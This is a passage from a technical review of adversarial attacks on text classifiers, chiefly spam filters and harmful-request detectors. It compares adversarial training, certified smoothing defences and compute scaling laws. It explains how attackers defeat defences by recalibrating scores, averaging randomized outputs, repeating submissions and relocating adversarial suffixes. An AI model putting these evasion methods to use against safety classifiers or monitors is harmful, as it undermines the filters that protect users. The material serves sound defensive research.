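| Undefended | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Trained on DeepWordBug's texts | 87.12% | 22.36% | 22.36% |
| Trained in embedding space (PGD) | 88.24% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| Undefended, confidence near 50% | 88.96% | 20.98% | 21.89% |
| Undefended, confidence near 100% | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
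| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |

Under the better test, DDi-AT kept about half a point of its apparent 39-point gain. Ordinary adversarial training kept its small gains, so those did not depend on disrupting the search in this way.

Recalibration failed on the model with confidence near 50%. For such cases, Raina and colleagues devised a second method that tries different temperatures and keeps the one at which an attack succeeds most often. It brought that model back to 17.82%. Recalibration submits only ordinary texts, but this second method is slower and requires many similar queries, which the operator of an online service might notice and block.

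Both methods assume that the attacker can read the logits, or scores precise enough to recover them. A service that returns only "100%" reveals neither. To imitate an attacker without that access, Raina and colleagues took texts that fooled the undefended model and submitted them to DDi-AT, which still classified 52.47% of them correctly. Extreme confidence can therefore hinder an attacker who lacks precise scores. But an operator could hide the same information by returning only a label, and some attacks still work under that restriction, such as ROCKET, Chen and colleagues' program of simple rules, which uses only whether a message passes.

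### Training at a higher temperature

The same study found that training at a high temperature gives a modest but real gain in robustness. Dividing the logits by a large number during training means the model has to push them further apart to fit the correct labels. An attacker may then need to change a text more to move it across the boundary between labels. Raina and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

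Training DeBERTa at a temperature of 200 raised its accuracy after recalibration from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug. The comparison model also used gradient normalization, which is why its accuracy under TextFooler was 18.79%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.56% to 87.55%. The TextFooler result varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.57 points.

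Without recalibration, the same model appeared to reach 56.62%, so only about a fifth of that gain was real. The benefit also depended on the amount of training data. On the full set of news articles, raising the training temperature from its ordinary value to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 training articles, the same change raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%.

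Later work adopted the method without the test. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, trained DeBERTa on the same reviews at a temperature of 10 and reported 47.84% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 9.94% without a defence. Raina and colleagues had measured 23.23% at that training temperature after recalibration. Wang and Lin cite the earlier study and discuss the illusion, but they ran their attacks at default settings, and their main text describes no recalibration. The two studies trained their models differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the reported gain could be illusory.

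### The price in accuracy

The genuine gains came with lower accuracy on unaltered reviews. Training on DeepWordBug's texts lowered clean accuracy by 1.84 points and gained 4.54 points under TextFooler. Another method, ASCC, moves words within the region of embedding space spanned by their synonyms. It left the model worse than the undefended one on both measures, by 1.19 points of clean accuracy and 2.69 points under TextFooler.

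Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how many texts arrive altered. If a share $a$ of all reviews comes from an attacker using TextFooler, and every error matters equally, training on DeepWordBug's texts raises overall accuracy only when

$$4.54\,a > 1.84\,(1 - a)$$

which requires $a$ to exceed about 29%. Against DeepWordBug itself, where the training gained 17.32 points, the break-even share is about 10%. The difference fits the conclusion of *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, that adversarial training strengthens models against the types of attack used in training.

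Few services would receive such a high share of altered texts. A filter's operator may still accept additional errors on ordinary texts, because a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm. If one error on an altered text does as much harm as 100 errors on ordinary ones, the break-even share for TextFooler falls to about 0.4%. But the operator can't tell from clean accuracy alone whether the additional errors are missed threats or false alarms.

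### Embeddings or attacked texts

PGD, the main embedding-space method in these comparisons, shifts a text's embeddings in several small steps that raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the shifted embeddings. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared PGD with training on altered texts. They trained BERT on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews and also tested it on Yelp business reviews, which were not used in training. The last column below averages the success rates of TextFooler, BAE, PSO and A2T. A2T is a faster attack designed for use in training.

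| Training method | Clean accuracy, film reviews | Clean accuracy, Yelp | Average attack success, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.27% | 87.06% | 62.0% |
| Texts altered by A2T | 83.58% | 83.62% | 56.1% |
| Texts altered by BERT-Attack | 84.61% | 80.41% | 56.1% |
| Back-translated texts | 84.96% | 87.77% | 56.5% |
| Embedding space (PGD) | 86.59% | 88.16% | 60.5% |

Training on attacked texts reduced the attacks' average success rate by about six points. It also reduced accuracy on Yelp by 3.4 points with A2T and 6.7 points with BERT-Attack, about two and ten times the respective losses on film reviews. Testing on the same kind of text as the training data can therefore understate the loss of accuracy. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that the original label no longer fits some altered texts, which makes them misleading training examples. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues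 supports this explanation.

Embedding-space training improved accuracy on unaltered text but gave little protection against attacks. TextFooler's success rate rose from 82.1% to 87.8%. Other studies disagree about whether such training helps or hurts. Raina and colleagues found that PGD training raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by about two points. Wang and Lin found that it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy from 9.94% to 5.35% but raised BERT's from 3.94% to 12.85%. The studies permitted embedding shifts of different sizes, which may explain some of the disagreement. Training on small shifts may also prepare a model poorly for an attack that replaces whole words.

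Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacked texts is indispensable for robustness, but their results for back-translation weaken this claim. Back-translation translates each training text into another language and back, without using any attack. It was almost as effective on the short film reviews, with little loss of accuracy and about a seventh of A2T's training time. On longer reviews from IMDB, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 63.8% to 41.6%, a larger reduction than any method that trained on attacked texts achieved.

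### What an adaptive evaluation must include

The default attacks in these studies were not adapted to the defences being tested. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences for language models, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that an evaluation should assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and has ample computing power.

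An evaluation of a text classifier should first specify whether the attacker can see the model's internals, its scores or only its labels. If a defence depends on hiding the scores, the evaluator should test it against attacks that use only labels. If the attacker can see the scores, the evaluator should recalibrate them before attacking. Raina and colleagues recommend the simpler recalibration method as a minimum for every evaluation because it takes little compute.

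The attack must also target the complete system and counter any part of the defence that disrupts its search. If a defence adds randomness, for example, the attacker can submit each candidate several times and average the scores. A sender can also resubmit a rejected message until it passes by chance, so the evaluation should count repeated attempts.

The evaluator should increase the query budget and search more thoroughly until accuracy stops falling. People also find attacks that programs miss, so Nasr and colleagues want evaluations to include human red-teaming.

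Texts that fooled another model can help check whether a direct attack is working, because an attacker who can read the target's scores should normally do better than one who reuses texts made for a different classifier. But DDi-AT's accuracy was 66.73% when DeepWordBug attacked it directly and only 48.53% on texts that DeepWordBug had made for the undefended model. Even before anyone recalibrated the scores, this suggested that the direct search was failing.

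People still need to check that the original label still fits each altered text that fools the classifier. The report should also give accuracy on unaltered text, or the false positive rate for a filter, with the defence switched on.

### A defence from 2025

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, introduced PURE, which changes how a model represents a text just before classifying it. The model turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and these lists form the rows of a matrix $X$. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of the variation among the rows, called the first principal component, and removes it:

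$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1)\,v_1^{\top}$$

The model then combines the remaining values into one representation of the whole text. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that attackers exploit dominant directions, so spreading the information more evenly should make the classifier's decisions more stable.

On Rotten Tomatoes, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.35% to 25.89%, with clean accuracy at 85.64%. The evaluation covered eight datasets, several models and nine competing defences, and used complete test sets where many earlier studies had used samples. But all three attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, came from the public library with default settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the library's attacks date from before 2021. Their main text describes no attack designed for PURE and no recalibration, although two of them, Wang and Lin, had discussed the illusion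 of robustness in their earlier benchmark.

PURE also uses random numbers to estimate the principal component quickly, and Wang and colleagues speculate that the unpredictability makes attacks harder. They compared this version with one that computes the component exactly. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the random version's accuracy under TextFooler was 17.22%, while the exact version's was 3.86%, barely above the undefended model's 2.32%. On SST2, another collection of film-review sentences, the random version reached 30.37%, the exact version 24.49% and the undefended model 6.32%, so most of the gain there did not depend on randomness. We can't tell from this comparison how much protection would survive repeated queries, because the two versions were trained separately and the exact one was also much less accurate on unaltered paraphrase pairs.

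An adaptive attacker would recalibrate PURE's scores and average them over repeated submissions. With access to the model's internals, the attacker could also compute gradients through the removal step, as the developers do when they train the model. Another easy test would be to reuse texts that fool an ordinary BERT classifier. Without such tests, the 25.89% on Rotten Tomatoes is only an upper limit on PURE's accuracy against an attacker who knows how it works.

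## Certified classifiers: what a guarantee covers and what it costs

A certified classifier's proof holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and can query it as often as they like, as long as the changes stay within the stated limit. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) built certified classifiers for spam, unreliable news, satirical news, news topics and film reviews. The emails in their spam collection average about 230 words, and the proof covers six changed words for at least half of them.

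### Voting over copies with most words deleted

CERT-ED uses randomized smoothing, which runs an ordinary classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. It deletes each word of each copy with probability $p$, independently of the others. The classifier is RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. Huang, Marchant and colleagues first train it on texts with words deleted in the same way, so that it can handle fragments.

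The proof works because the deletions often remove the attacker's words. Suppose the attacker replaces $r$ words, and we delete the same positions from the original and the altered text. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all $r$ positions where the texts differ, so the two copies become identical and get the same label.

Let $m$ be the probability that a copy of the original gets the correct label, and $m'$ the same probability for the altered text. At least one replaced word survives in a share $1 - p^r$ of the copies. In the worst case all of those had the correct label before the attack and lose it, so

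$$m' \geq m - (1 - p^r) = m - 1 + p^r$$

With two labels, the vote stays correct if $m'$ is above one half, which the bound guarantees when $p^r > 1.5 - m$. For $m = 0.99$ and $p = 0.9$, the condition is $0.9^r > 0.51$. Since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ about 0.48, the certificate covers six replacements. If $p$ is 0.5 instead, a single replacement brings $p^r$ down to 0.5, so the certificate covers none. A perfect classifier with $m = 1$ would do no better, because $p^r$ would still have to exceed 0.5. Covering more replacements therefore requires deleting most of the text.

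With more than two labels, a rival label may gain what the correct one loses. If the runner-up has probability $m_2$ on the original text, the condition becomes

$$p^r > \frac{2 + m_2 - m}{2}$$

which is the same as before when there are only two labels.

Attackers can also insert or remove words. Inserted words disappear from a copy just as replaced ones do, so the certificate in the example again covers six insertions. Removing words helps the attacker much less, and a certificate against removals alone would cover 37 removals. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that replacement is the worst case, so a certificate for six replacements also covers any six edits that mix replacements, insertions and removals.

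Nobody can compute $m$ exactly, because a text of 230 words has $2^{230}$ possible copies. CERT-ED chooses the label from 1,000 random copies and uses 4,000 more to estimate how low $m$ could be. The confidence level is 95%, so for any given text there is up to a 5% chance that an unlucky sample produces an invalid certificate.

### What longer guarantees cost in accuracy

Under the formula, no certificate can cover more edits than it would if $m$ were 1. The table compares this ceiling with CERT-ED's results on SpamAssassin, a public collection of emails, and on IMDB's film reviews. The emails and reviews each average about 230 words.

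| Deletion rate | Words left of 230 | Ceiling on edits | SpamAssassin accuracy | Median edits covered | IMDB accuracy | Median edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 230 | | 98.02% | | 93.47% | |
| 50% | 115 | 0 | 98.19% | 0 | 94.34% | 0 |
| 80% | 46 | 3 | 97.81% | 3 | 89.60% | 1 |
| 90% | 23 | 6 | 97.81% | 6 | 88.26% | 2 |
| 95% | 12 | 13 | 97.81% | 10 | 85.58% | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 68 | 84.19% | 25 | 68.02% | 6 |

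With 95% of each email removed, the spam filter made only about five more errors on 2,378 test emails than the undefended one. Accuracy fell much more on the reviews. Huang, Marchant and colleagues point out that an advertisement is usually recognizable from many parts of its text, while the verdict of a review can depend on one adjective. They report overall accuracy but no false positive rate.

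Certified accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly and certifies up to a given number of edits. The medians above treat a misclassified text as certified for zero edits. On SpamAssassin at 90% deletion, certified accuracy is therefore at least 50% for six edits. It is zero for seven edits because the ceiling is six. On IMDB, it is at least 50% for two edits.

At the same deletion rate, the unreliable-news and satirical-news classifiers each lost about one point of clean accuracy. The median guarantee covered six edits for unreliable news and five for satirical news. News-topic items average only 38 words, so each copy keeps about four words after deletion. Accuracy on these items fell from 94.84% to 91.72%, and the median guarantee covered three edits.

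### Running time

Classifying and certifying one SpamAssassin email took an average of 3.3 seconds on an A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres. Averages for the other collections ranged from 2.4 seconds for short news items to 5.8 seconds for satirical articles. Deleting words shortens the copies, which reduces the computation. At 90% deletion, the 5,000 copies total about 115,000 words, 500 times as many as the email itself. RanMASK, an earlier method, blanks words out instead of deleting them, so its copies keep their full length. It took 13.9 seconds per email.

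Certifying a million emails a day at 3.3 seconds each would take about 38 of these processors running around the clock. An operator could certify only a sample of the mail and run the 1,000-copy vote on the rest. If processing time is proportional to the number of copies, about eight processors would be enough. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the copies can run in parallel on any number of processors. That shortens the delay for each message but doesn't reduce the total computation.

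### Attacks on the certified classifiers

Huang, Marchant and colleagues also ran five published attacks against CERT-ED at 90% deletion, without limiting the attacks to six edits. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Attack | SpamAssassin, undefended | SpamAssassin, CERT-ED | IMDB, undefended | IMDB, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 36.20% | 95.45% | 8.00% | 54.00% |
| BERT-Attack | 54.55% | 94.70% | 9.20% | 55.30% |
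| DeepWordBug | 80.20% | 94.30% | 30.00% | 49.90% |
| BAE-I (inserts words) | 94.80% | 94.90% | 28.10% | 71.10% |
| CLARE | 92.05% | 95.20% | 50.30% | 82.30% |

These figures probably overstate the protection. The evaluation stopped each attack after ten minutes and counted a time-out as a failure. TextFooler averaged 12 seconds per review against the undefended IMDB classifier and 173 seconds against CERT-ED, while CLARE averaged 504 seconds, close to the 600-second limit. The voting also used only 100 random copies in these tests, so the scores that guide an attack's search were coarse and noisy.

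As with DDi-AT, texts altered to fool another model suggest that the direct attack on CERT-ED missed some adversarial examples. TextFooler fooled the undefended spam filter on about 61% of the emails. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues submitted those altered emails to CERT-ED, its accuracy on them fell from 98.70% to 94.31%, a drop equal to about 2.7% of the whole sample. The direct attack had access to CERT-ED's scores but caused errors on only about 1.8% of the sample. On IMDB, however, the direct attack did far more damage than the reused texts.

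### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words $n$:

$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

For SpamAssassin, the minimum deletion rate $p_{\min}$ is 90% and $k$ is 23. An email of 230 words then loses 90% of its words on average, one of 460 loses 95%, and one of 1,150 loses 98%, leaving about 23 words in each case. Longer emails can get larger certificates because their deletion rate is higher. The minimum rate prevents short emails from ending up with no certificate.

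The proof is complicated by the fact that an attacker who inserts or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The algorithm checks every combination of replacements, insertions and removals up to a given total. For each one, it groups the copies by the number of words they keep and assumes the classifier's errors fall where they do the most harm. The extra calculation accounts for less than 5% of the running time.

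A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length. For each group, it uses the training data to find the number of words to keep that gives the longest certificates while certified accuracy stays above a chosen minimum. This search was done once per collection and took 8 to 12 hours of GPU time each.

| Method | SpamAssassin accuracy | Mean edits covered | Seconds per email | IMDB accuracy | Mean edits covered |
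|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 97.81% | 5.03 | 3.3 | 88.26% | 2.35 |
| AdaptDel | 97.73% | 6.25 | 4.1 | 87.99% | 2.86 |
| AdaptDel+ | 96.93% | 12.35 | 1.9 | 88.06% | 2.77 |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues describe the gain as "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the size of the certified region, which is the number of different texts that a certificate covers. In a text of 200 words with a vocabulary of 50,000, an attacker can replace one word in about 10 million ways and insert one in about as many. Each further edit multiplies the number of possible texts by a few million, or between six and seven orders of magnitude, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to four or five more edits. On SpamAssassin, the mean gain was about seven edits, since long emails gained the most.

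A higher fixed deletion rate achieves most of that gain without adapting to length. On SpamAssassin, the median certified region contained about $10^{39}$ texts for CERT-ED at 90% deletion, the setting used in the comparison, and about $10^{73}$ for AdaptDel+. CERT-ED at a fixed 95% deletion reached $10^{67}$, with higher clean accuracy than AdaptDel+.

Against real attacks, AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED. On samples of 200 texts, with up to two hours and 3,000 queries per text, TextFooler left AdaptDel with 94.0% accuracy on SpamAssassin and CERT-ED with 95.0%. A classifier trained with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training in embedding space, fell to 51.0%. But a certified classifier isn't the most robust one against every attack. On IMDB, the FreeLB classifier kept 73.0% accuracy under BAE-I, compared with 69.0% for CERT-ED, and it was also more accurate on unaltered reviews.

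### Earlier certificates for synonym lists

Certification of text classifiers began with a narrower guarantee, against synonym swaps. Huang, Marchant and colleagues recount that in 2019 researchers including Po-Sen Huang and Robin Jia used interval bounds to provide it. Each word has a fixed list of permitted substitutes. The method looks up the numbers that represent each substitute and records the smallest and largest value in every position. From these, it calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce.

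If one number lies between 0.4 and 0.7 across the synonyms of "free", another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and a layer doubles the first and subtracts the second, the layer's output must lie between 0.5 and 1.3. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other, no combination of listed synonyms can change the predicted label. One such calculation covers every combination, however many words the attacker swaps, without random sampling.

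The ranges are wider than they need to be, because the extreme values may come from different synonyms. They also tend to widen with each layer, so developers have to train the network specially to keep them narrow. As Cullen and colleagues explain, the method also restricts the choice of architecture and takes more computing time and memory as the model grows. Later researchers turned to smoothing, which works with almost any classifier. Some still used synonyms; *CluCERT* (2025), for example, makes its random copies by replacing words with similar ones.

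A synonym certificate covers replacing words with listed synonyms anywhere in the text, but not inserting even one word. Deletion certificates cover changes involving any word, including misspellings, but only a few changes per text. Text-CRS, a 2024 method, aimed to cover insertions and removals by certifying changes to the embeddings. Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculated that, for texts of more than two words, its certificates do not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary insertion or removal.

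### Certificates that depend on a low threshold

A certificate can come from a high deletion rate or a low threshold. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified detectors of harmful requests made by instructing language models such as GPT-4o to judge a prompt. They blanked out or replaced at random only 10% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in their copies of each prompt. For blanking, the bound is again $m - 1 + p^r$, which guarantees nothing when $p = 0.1$ and the threshold is one half.

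They set the threshold at 0.000046 instead. If the detector gives each copy a 0 or a 1, 46 harmful verdicts in a million are enough to flag a prompt. The bound can then cover up to four replaced tokens, though the GPT-4o detector's certificates covered about two on average, using a million copies per prompt. It needs that many copies because the certificate holds only if $m$ is extremely close to 1, which a small sample can't establish. In representative configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average number of tokens covered to zero.

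Such a low threshold could flag many harmless prompts. Chen, Wei and colleagues chose it by testing harmless prompts from a public benchmark, and they acknowledge that this does not independently estimate the false positive rate. They also proved that for blanked-out tokens, no better bound can be derived from $m$ alone. A longer certificate would require more information about the classifier's behavior or a different way of making the copies.

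### Whether the guarantee is worth having

The argument for certification is that it settles part of the contest between attackers and defenders. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), which is not specific to text, calls it a resolution to the "cat-and-mouse game" of attacks. A defence that only disrupts an attacker's search can fail once the attacker recalibrates its scores or searches for longer. Neither tactic works against a valid certificate, because no change within the certified limit alters the classifier's prediction.

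Many of the changes a spammer would make exceed the limit. TextFooler changed about one word in six on short film reviews, and at that rate it would change 38 words in a 230-word email. A sender can also paste in a paragraph of harmless text, or have a language model rewrite the whole message. The vote may still catch the altered message, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

Cullen and colleagues object that a certificate does not show that the label is right. A classifier that labelled every email harmless would get an unlimited certificate for each one, because no edit could change the label. Similarly, if a filter labels an email harmless after a spammer has altered it, and certifies that label for up to six edits, the certificate proves only that any version within six edits would also be labelled harmless.

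Some small edits ought to change the label. A genuine notice from a bank and a phishing copy of it may differ only in the web address, which counts as one word. If a filter's guarantee covers any one-word edit to either message, the filter must give both the same label and so mislabel one of them. Chen, Wei and colleagues estimated that someone would have to alter about three tokens, on average, to remove the harmful meaning from each of their 50 test requests. Certificates covering many more altered tokens than theirs did would therefore force the detector to flag harmless requests.

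Supporters can reply that partial protection is better than none, and on SpamAssassin it reduced accuracy very little. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can improve security, but they expect operators to neglect other measures because of the word "guarantee". They also warn that an attacker who can see the size of each certificate learns where to search, so an operator should keep it private. They consider a missing certificate the only dependable signal, which an operator could use to pick out messages for a closer check.

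## Spam classifiers of different sizes: the compute cost of attack and defence

A robustness certificate requires thousands of extra classifier runs for every email. Adversarial training doesn't prove that the filter is robust, but the developer does the extra computation before deploying it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how well adversarial training works as the classifier grows and as attacker and defender use more computing power.

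The classifiers came from two families of openly released language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. All the Pythia models had the same pretraining (general training on text before training for a particular task), which covered 300 billion tokens. As classifiers, they had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, while the common version of BERT has about 110 million. The newer Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

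Howe and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. Four of the tasks were recognizing spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and picking the less harmful of two. Only the Pythia models attempted the other two, which were checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. On unaltered emails, even the smallest spam classifier was right at least 98.0% of the time, and the largest Pythia model 99.0%.

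All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the end of a text. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. GCG, a white-box attack, uses the classifier's gradients to improve the string step by step. BEAST builds the string one token at a time, keeps the most promising versions, and needs only the classifier's outputs. The strings look like lists of unrelated words, and a spam email that ends with one is still recognizably spam. An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mislabel a text it had classified correctly, whether that text is spam or legitimate. The spam figures therefore include legitimate email that gets blocked, which doesn't help a spammer, as well as spam that gets through.

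### Size without adversarial training

Larger models were often, but not always, harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the task of comparing word lengths. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

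Studies of other models that score text found no dependable benefit from size either. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested three reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers while developers train it. Small edits to a bad answer made it outscore a good one in 86.0% of cases for the model with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% for the one with 3 billion and 84.0% for the one with 8 billion. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive wording swayed a 70-billion-parameter judge model more often than the 8-billion-parameter version. Some larger misinformation classifiers were also easier to fool than smaller ones.

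The effect of spending more on an attack was much more predictable. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $C$ the compute spent on each text, the results roughly followed

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = k\,C^{a}$$

where $k$ and $a$ are constants for a given model, task and attack. Suppose that $a$ is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time, so the left side is 0.11. Spending 100 times as much compute multiplies it by 10, which raises the success rate to about 53%. A success rate at one attack budget is therefore a single point on a rising curve.

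Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less. BEAST on spam was an exception, where extra compute helped more against larger models. Each attempt also takes more compute against a larger model, because every query runs the whole model, but this deters some attackers more than others. For chatbots, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that moving from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed by 20 for a compute-intensive gradient-based attack, but by only 2.8 for a lighter attack that used ready-made templates.

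### The training loop

Howe and colleagues started from the classifiers they had already trained and repeated four steps:

1. Attack 200 texts from the training set, using the current version of the classifier as the target.
2. Add the altered texts, with their original labels, to a growing pool.
3. Draw 1,000 texts for training, with up to 800 from the pool and the rest from the 20,000 unaltered ones. Favour recent attacks and those on which the classifier does worst.
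4. Train the classifier on these 1,000 texts, save a copy and begin the next round.

A fixed attack soon stops finding errors during training, so the training attack increased from 8 search steps to 64. The main evaluation used a GCG attack with 128 steps, twice the training maximum.

Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on film reviews had lowered it in several earlier studies. One likely reason is that the added strings leave the original wording intact, so the labels in the pool are nearly always right. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a spam filter's false alarms increased.

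Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more compute in total, because each round cost more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on this by reanalysing the published data under a plan registered in advance. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10%, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. For eight spam classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to reach it grew with the number of parameters $N$ as

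$$\text{training compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. Doubling a model's size thus raised the cost of making it robust by about 52%. Pretraining compute doubles with each doubling of size, so the cost of robustness fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The largest needed only about a twelfth as many training examples as the smallest. The exponents for the other three tasks in the reanalysis were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49.

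The smallest models trained for 60 rounds while the attack slowly grew stronger, and the largest trained for as few as five. Canale notes that this difference may have inflated the small models' compute figures and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models shared one schedule, but the interval for their exponent, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question.

### The balance of attack and defence

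To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs, per text, to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. If $D$ is the defence compute and $A$ the attack compute, a straight line on this plot means

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope and $c$ sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles $D$ forces the attacker to double $A$. On spam, every model had a slope below 1, so the attacker could keep the same success rate with a smaller proportional increase.

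For example, if the slope is 0.7, doubling the defender's training compute ten times multiplies it by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and multiplies the attack compute by $1{,}024^{0.7} = 2^7 = 128$. To make the attacker use twice as much compute, the defender must use about 2.7 times as much.

A defender can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models lay further up and to the left, so an attacker needed more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. With a slope of 0.7, the ratio of attack to defence compute is $c\,D^{-0.3}$, so a thousandfold increase in defence compute $D$ cuts it to about an eighth. If the larger model's $c$ were ten times as high, the ratio would still rise slightly. Howe and colleagues conclude that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

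That forecast extends a trend beyond the largest model Howe and colleagues tested, and it assumes that the attacker keeps using the attack from training. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker used a different attack or put the added text somewhere else. Howe and colleagues suggest that the slopes might improve if training examples were generated by changing the model's internal representations, which takes less compute than searching for tokens. But the protection may not carry over to real text, since embedding-space training gave weak results on film reviews.

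### One training run, many messages

Even a line well above parity wouldn't show that the attacker uses more compute overall. The developer does adversarial training once, while the attacker needs compute for each text. The plot also leaves out the compute the operator uses to run the classifier on every message.

These amounts of compute are easier to compare in passes, where one pass is the compute needed to classify one email. The usual approximation is that a pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and pretraining takes six. Pretraining a Pythia model on 300 billion tokens therefore takes as much compute as 3 billion passes over emails of 300 tokens, whatever the model's size. The other amounts can be calculated from their shares of pretraining compute.

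| Task | Share of pretraining compute | Cost in passes |
|---|---|---|
| Classify one email | | 1 |
| Attack one email | 0.0001% | 3,000 |
| Light adversarial training | 0.001% | 30,000 |
| Training to Canale's target, 2.6 billion parameters | 0.03% | 900,000 |
| Training to Canale's target, 7.6 million parameters | 0.3% | 9,000,000 |

On spam, an attack of the strength in the table succeeded about half the time against Pythia models without adversarial training, and less than 10% of the time after the light adversarial training. At that lower rate, an attacker needs more than ten attempts, or more than 30,000 passes, for each email that gets through. That is at least as much compute as the defender used for the whole training run.

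The defence loses this apparent advantage when a spammer sends one successful email to a million people. The attack then takes about 0.03 passes per recipient, while the operator has to run a full pass on each copy. Compute is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort when they test messages on an online filter, because those queries run on the operator's processors. Without a copy of the classifier, that attacker cannot run GCG and is limited by the number of queries they can make.

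A busy spam filter soon uses more compute classifying email than it took to train. At a million emails a day, the 2.6-billion-parameter classifier reaches that point in less than a day, after 900,000 passes. The largest Pythia classifier needs about 1,500 times as much compute per email as the smallest and is one percentage point more accurate on unaltered spam and legitimate mail. Operators can save some compute by using a small specialized model, or by screening most messages first with a classifier that needs less compute. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a 395-million-parameter moderation classifier that costs about a hundredth as much per call as a model that reasons before it answers.

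### Attacks outside the training set

A developer needs to do adversarial training only once if it also protects against later attacks. Howe and colleagues found that training against GCG gave strong protection against the weaker BEAST attack at every model size. Training against the weak RandomToken attack worked less well. It cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and by even less against larger models. In Canale's reanalysis, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% for every model trained this way, on all four tasks.

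Moving the added string had a larger effect. During training, the string was always at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through an email, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the attacker put it at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. Howe and colleagues ran this last test only once per model because it took a lot of compute. The result still matters for a real filter, because a spammer can easily move the string to the top of an email and has no reason to keep it in the position used in training. The developer could train the filter on several positions, but would have to anticipate them.

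Filtering out text with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, would not have solved the problem either. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity on 21 examples before and after BEAST altered them, and average perplexity rose in only nine. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary texts that any cut-off would have blocked many harmless ones or missed many attacks.

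Tamber and colleagues studied transfer across a wider range of attacks. They worked with reward models and two kinds of search model, including rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a query. Someone attacking a reranker wants an irrelevant page to appear first, or wants to hide an advertisement in a relevant one. During training, Tamber and colleagues altered each text and added a penalty whenever the altered version $x'$ scored higher than the original $x$:

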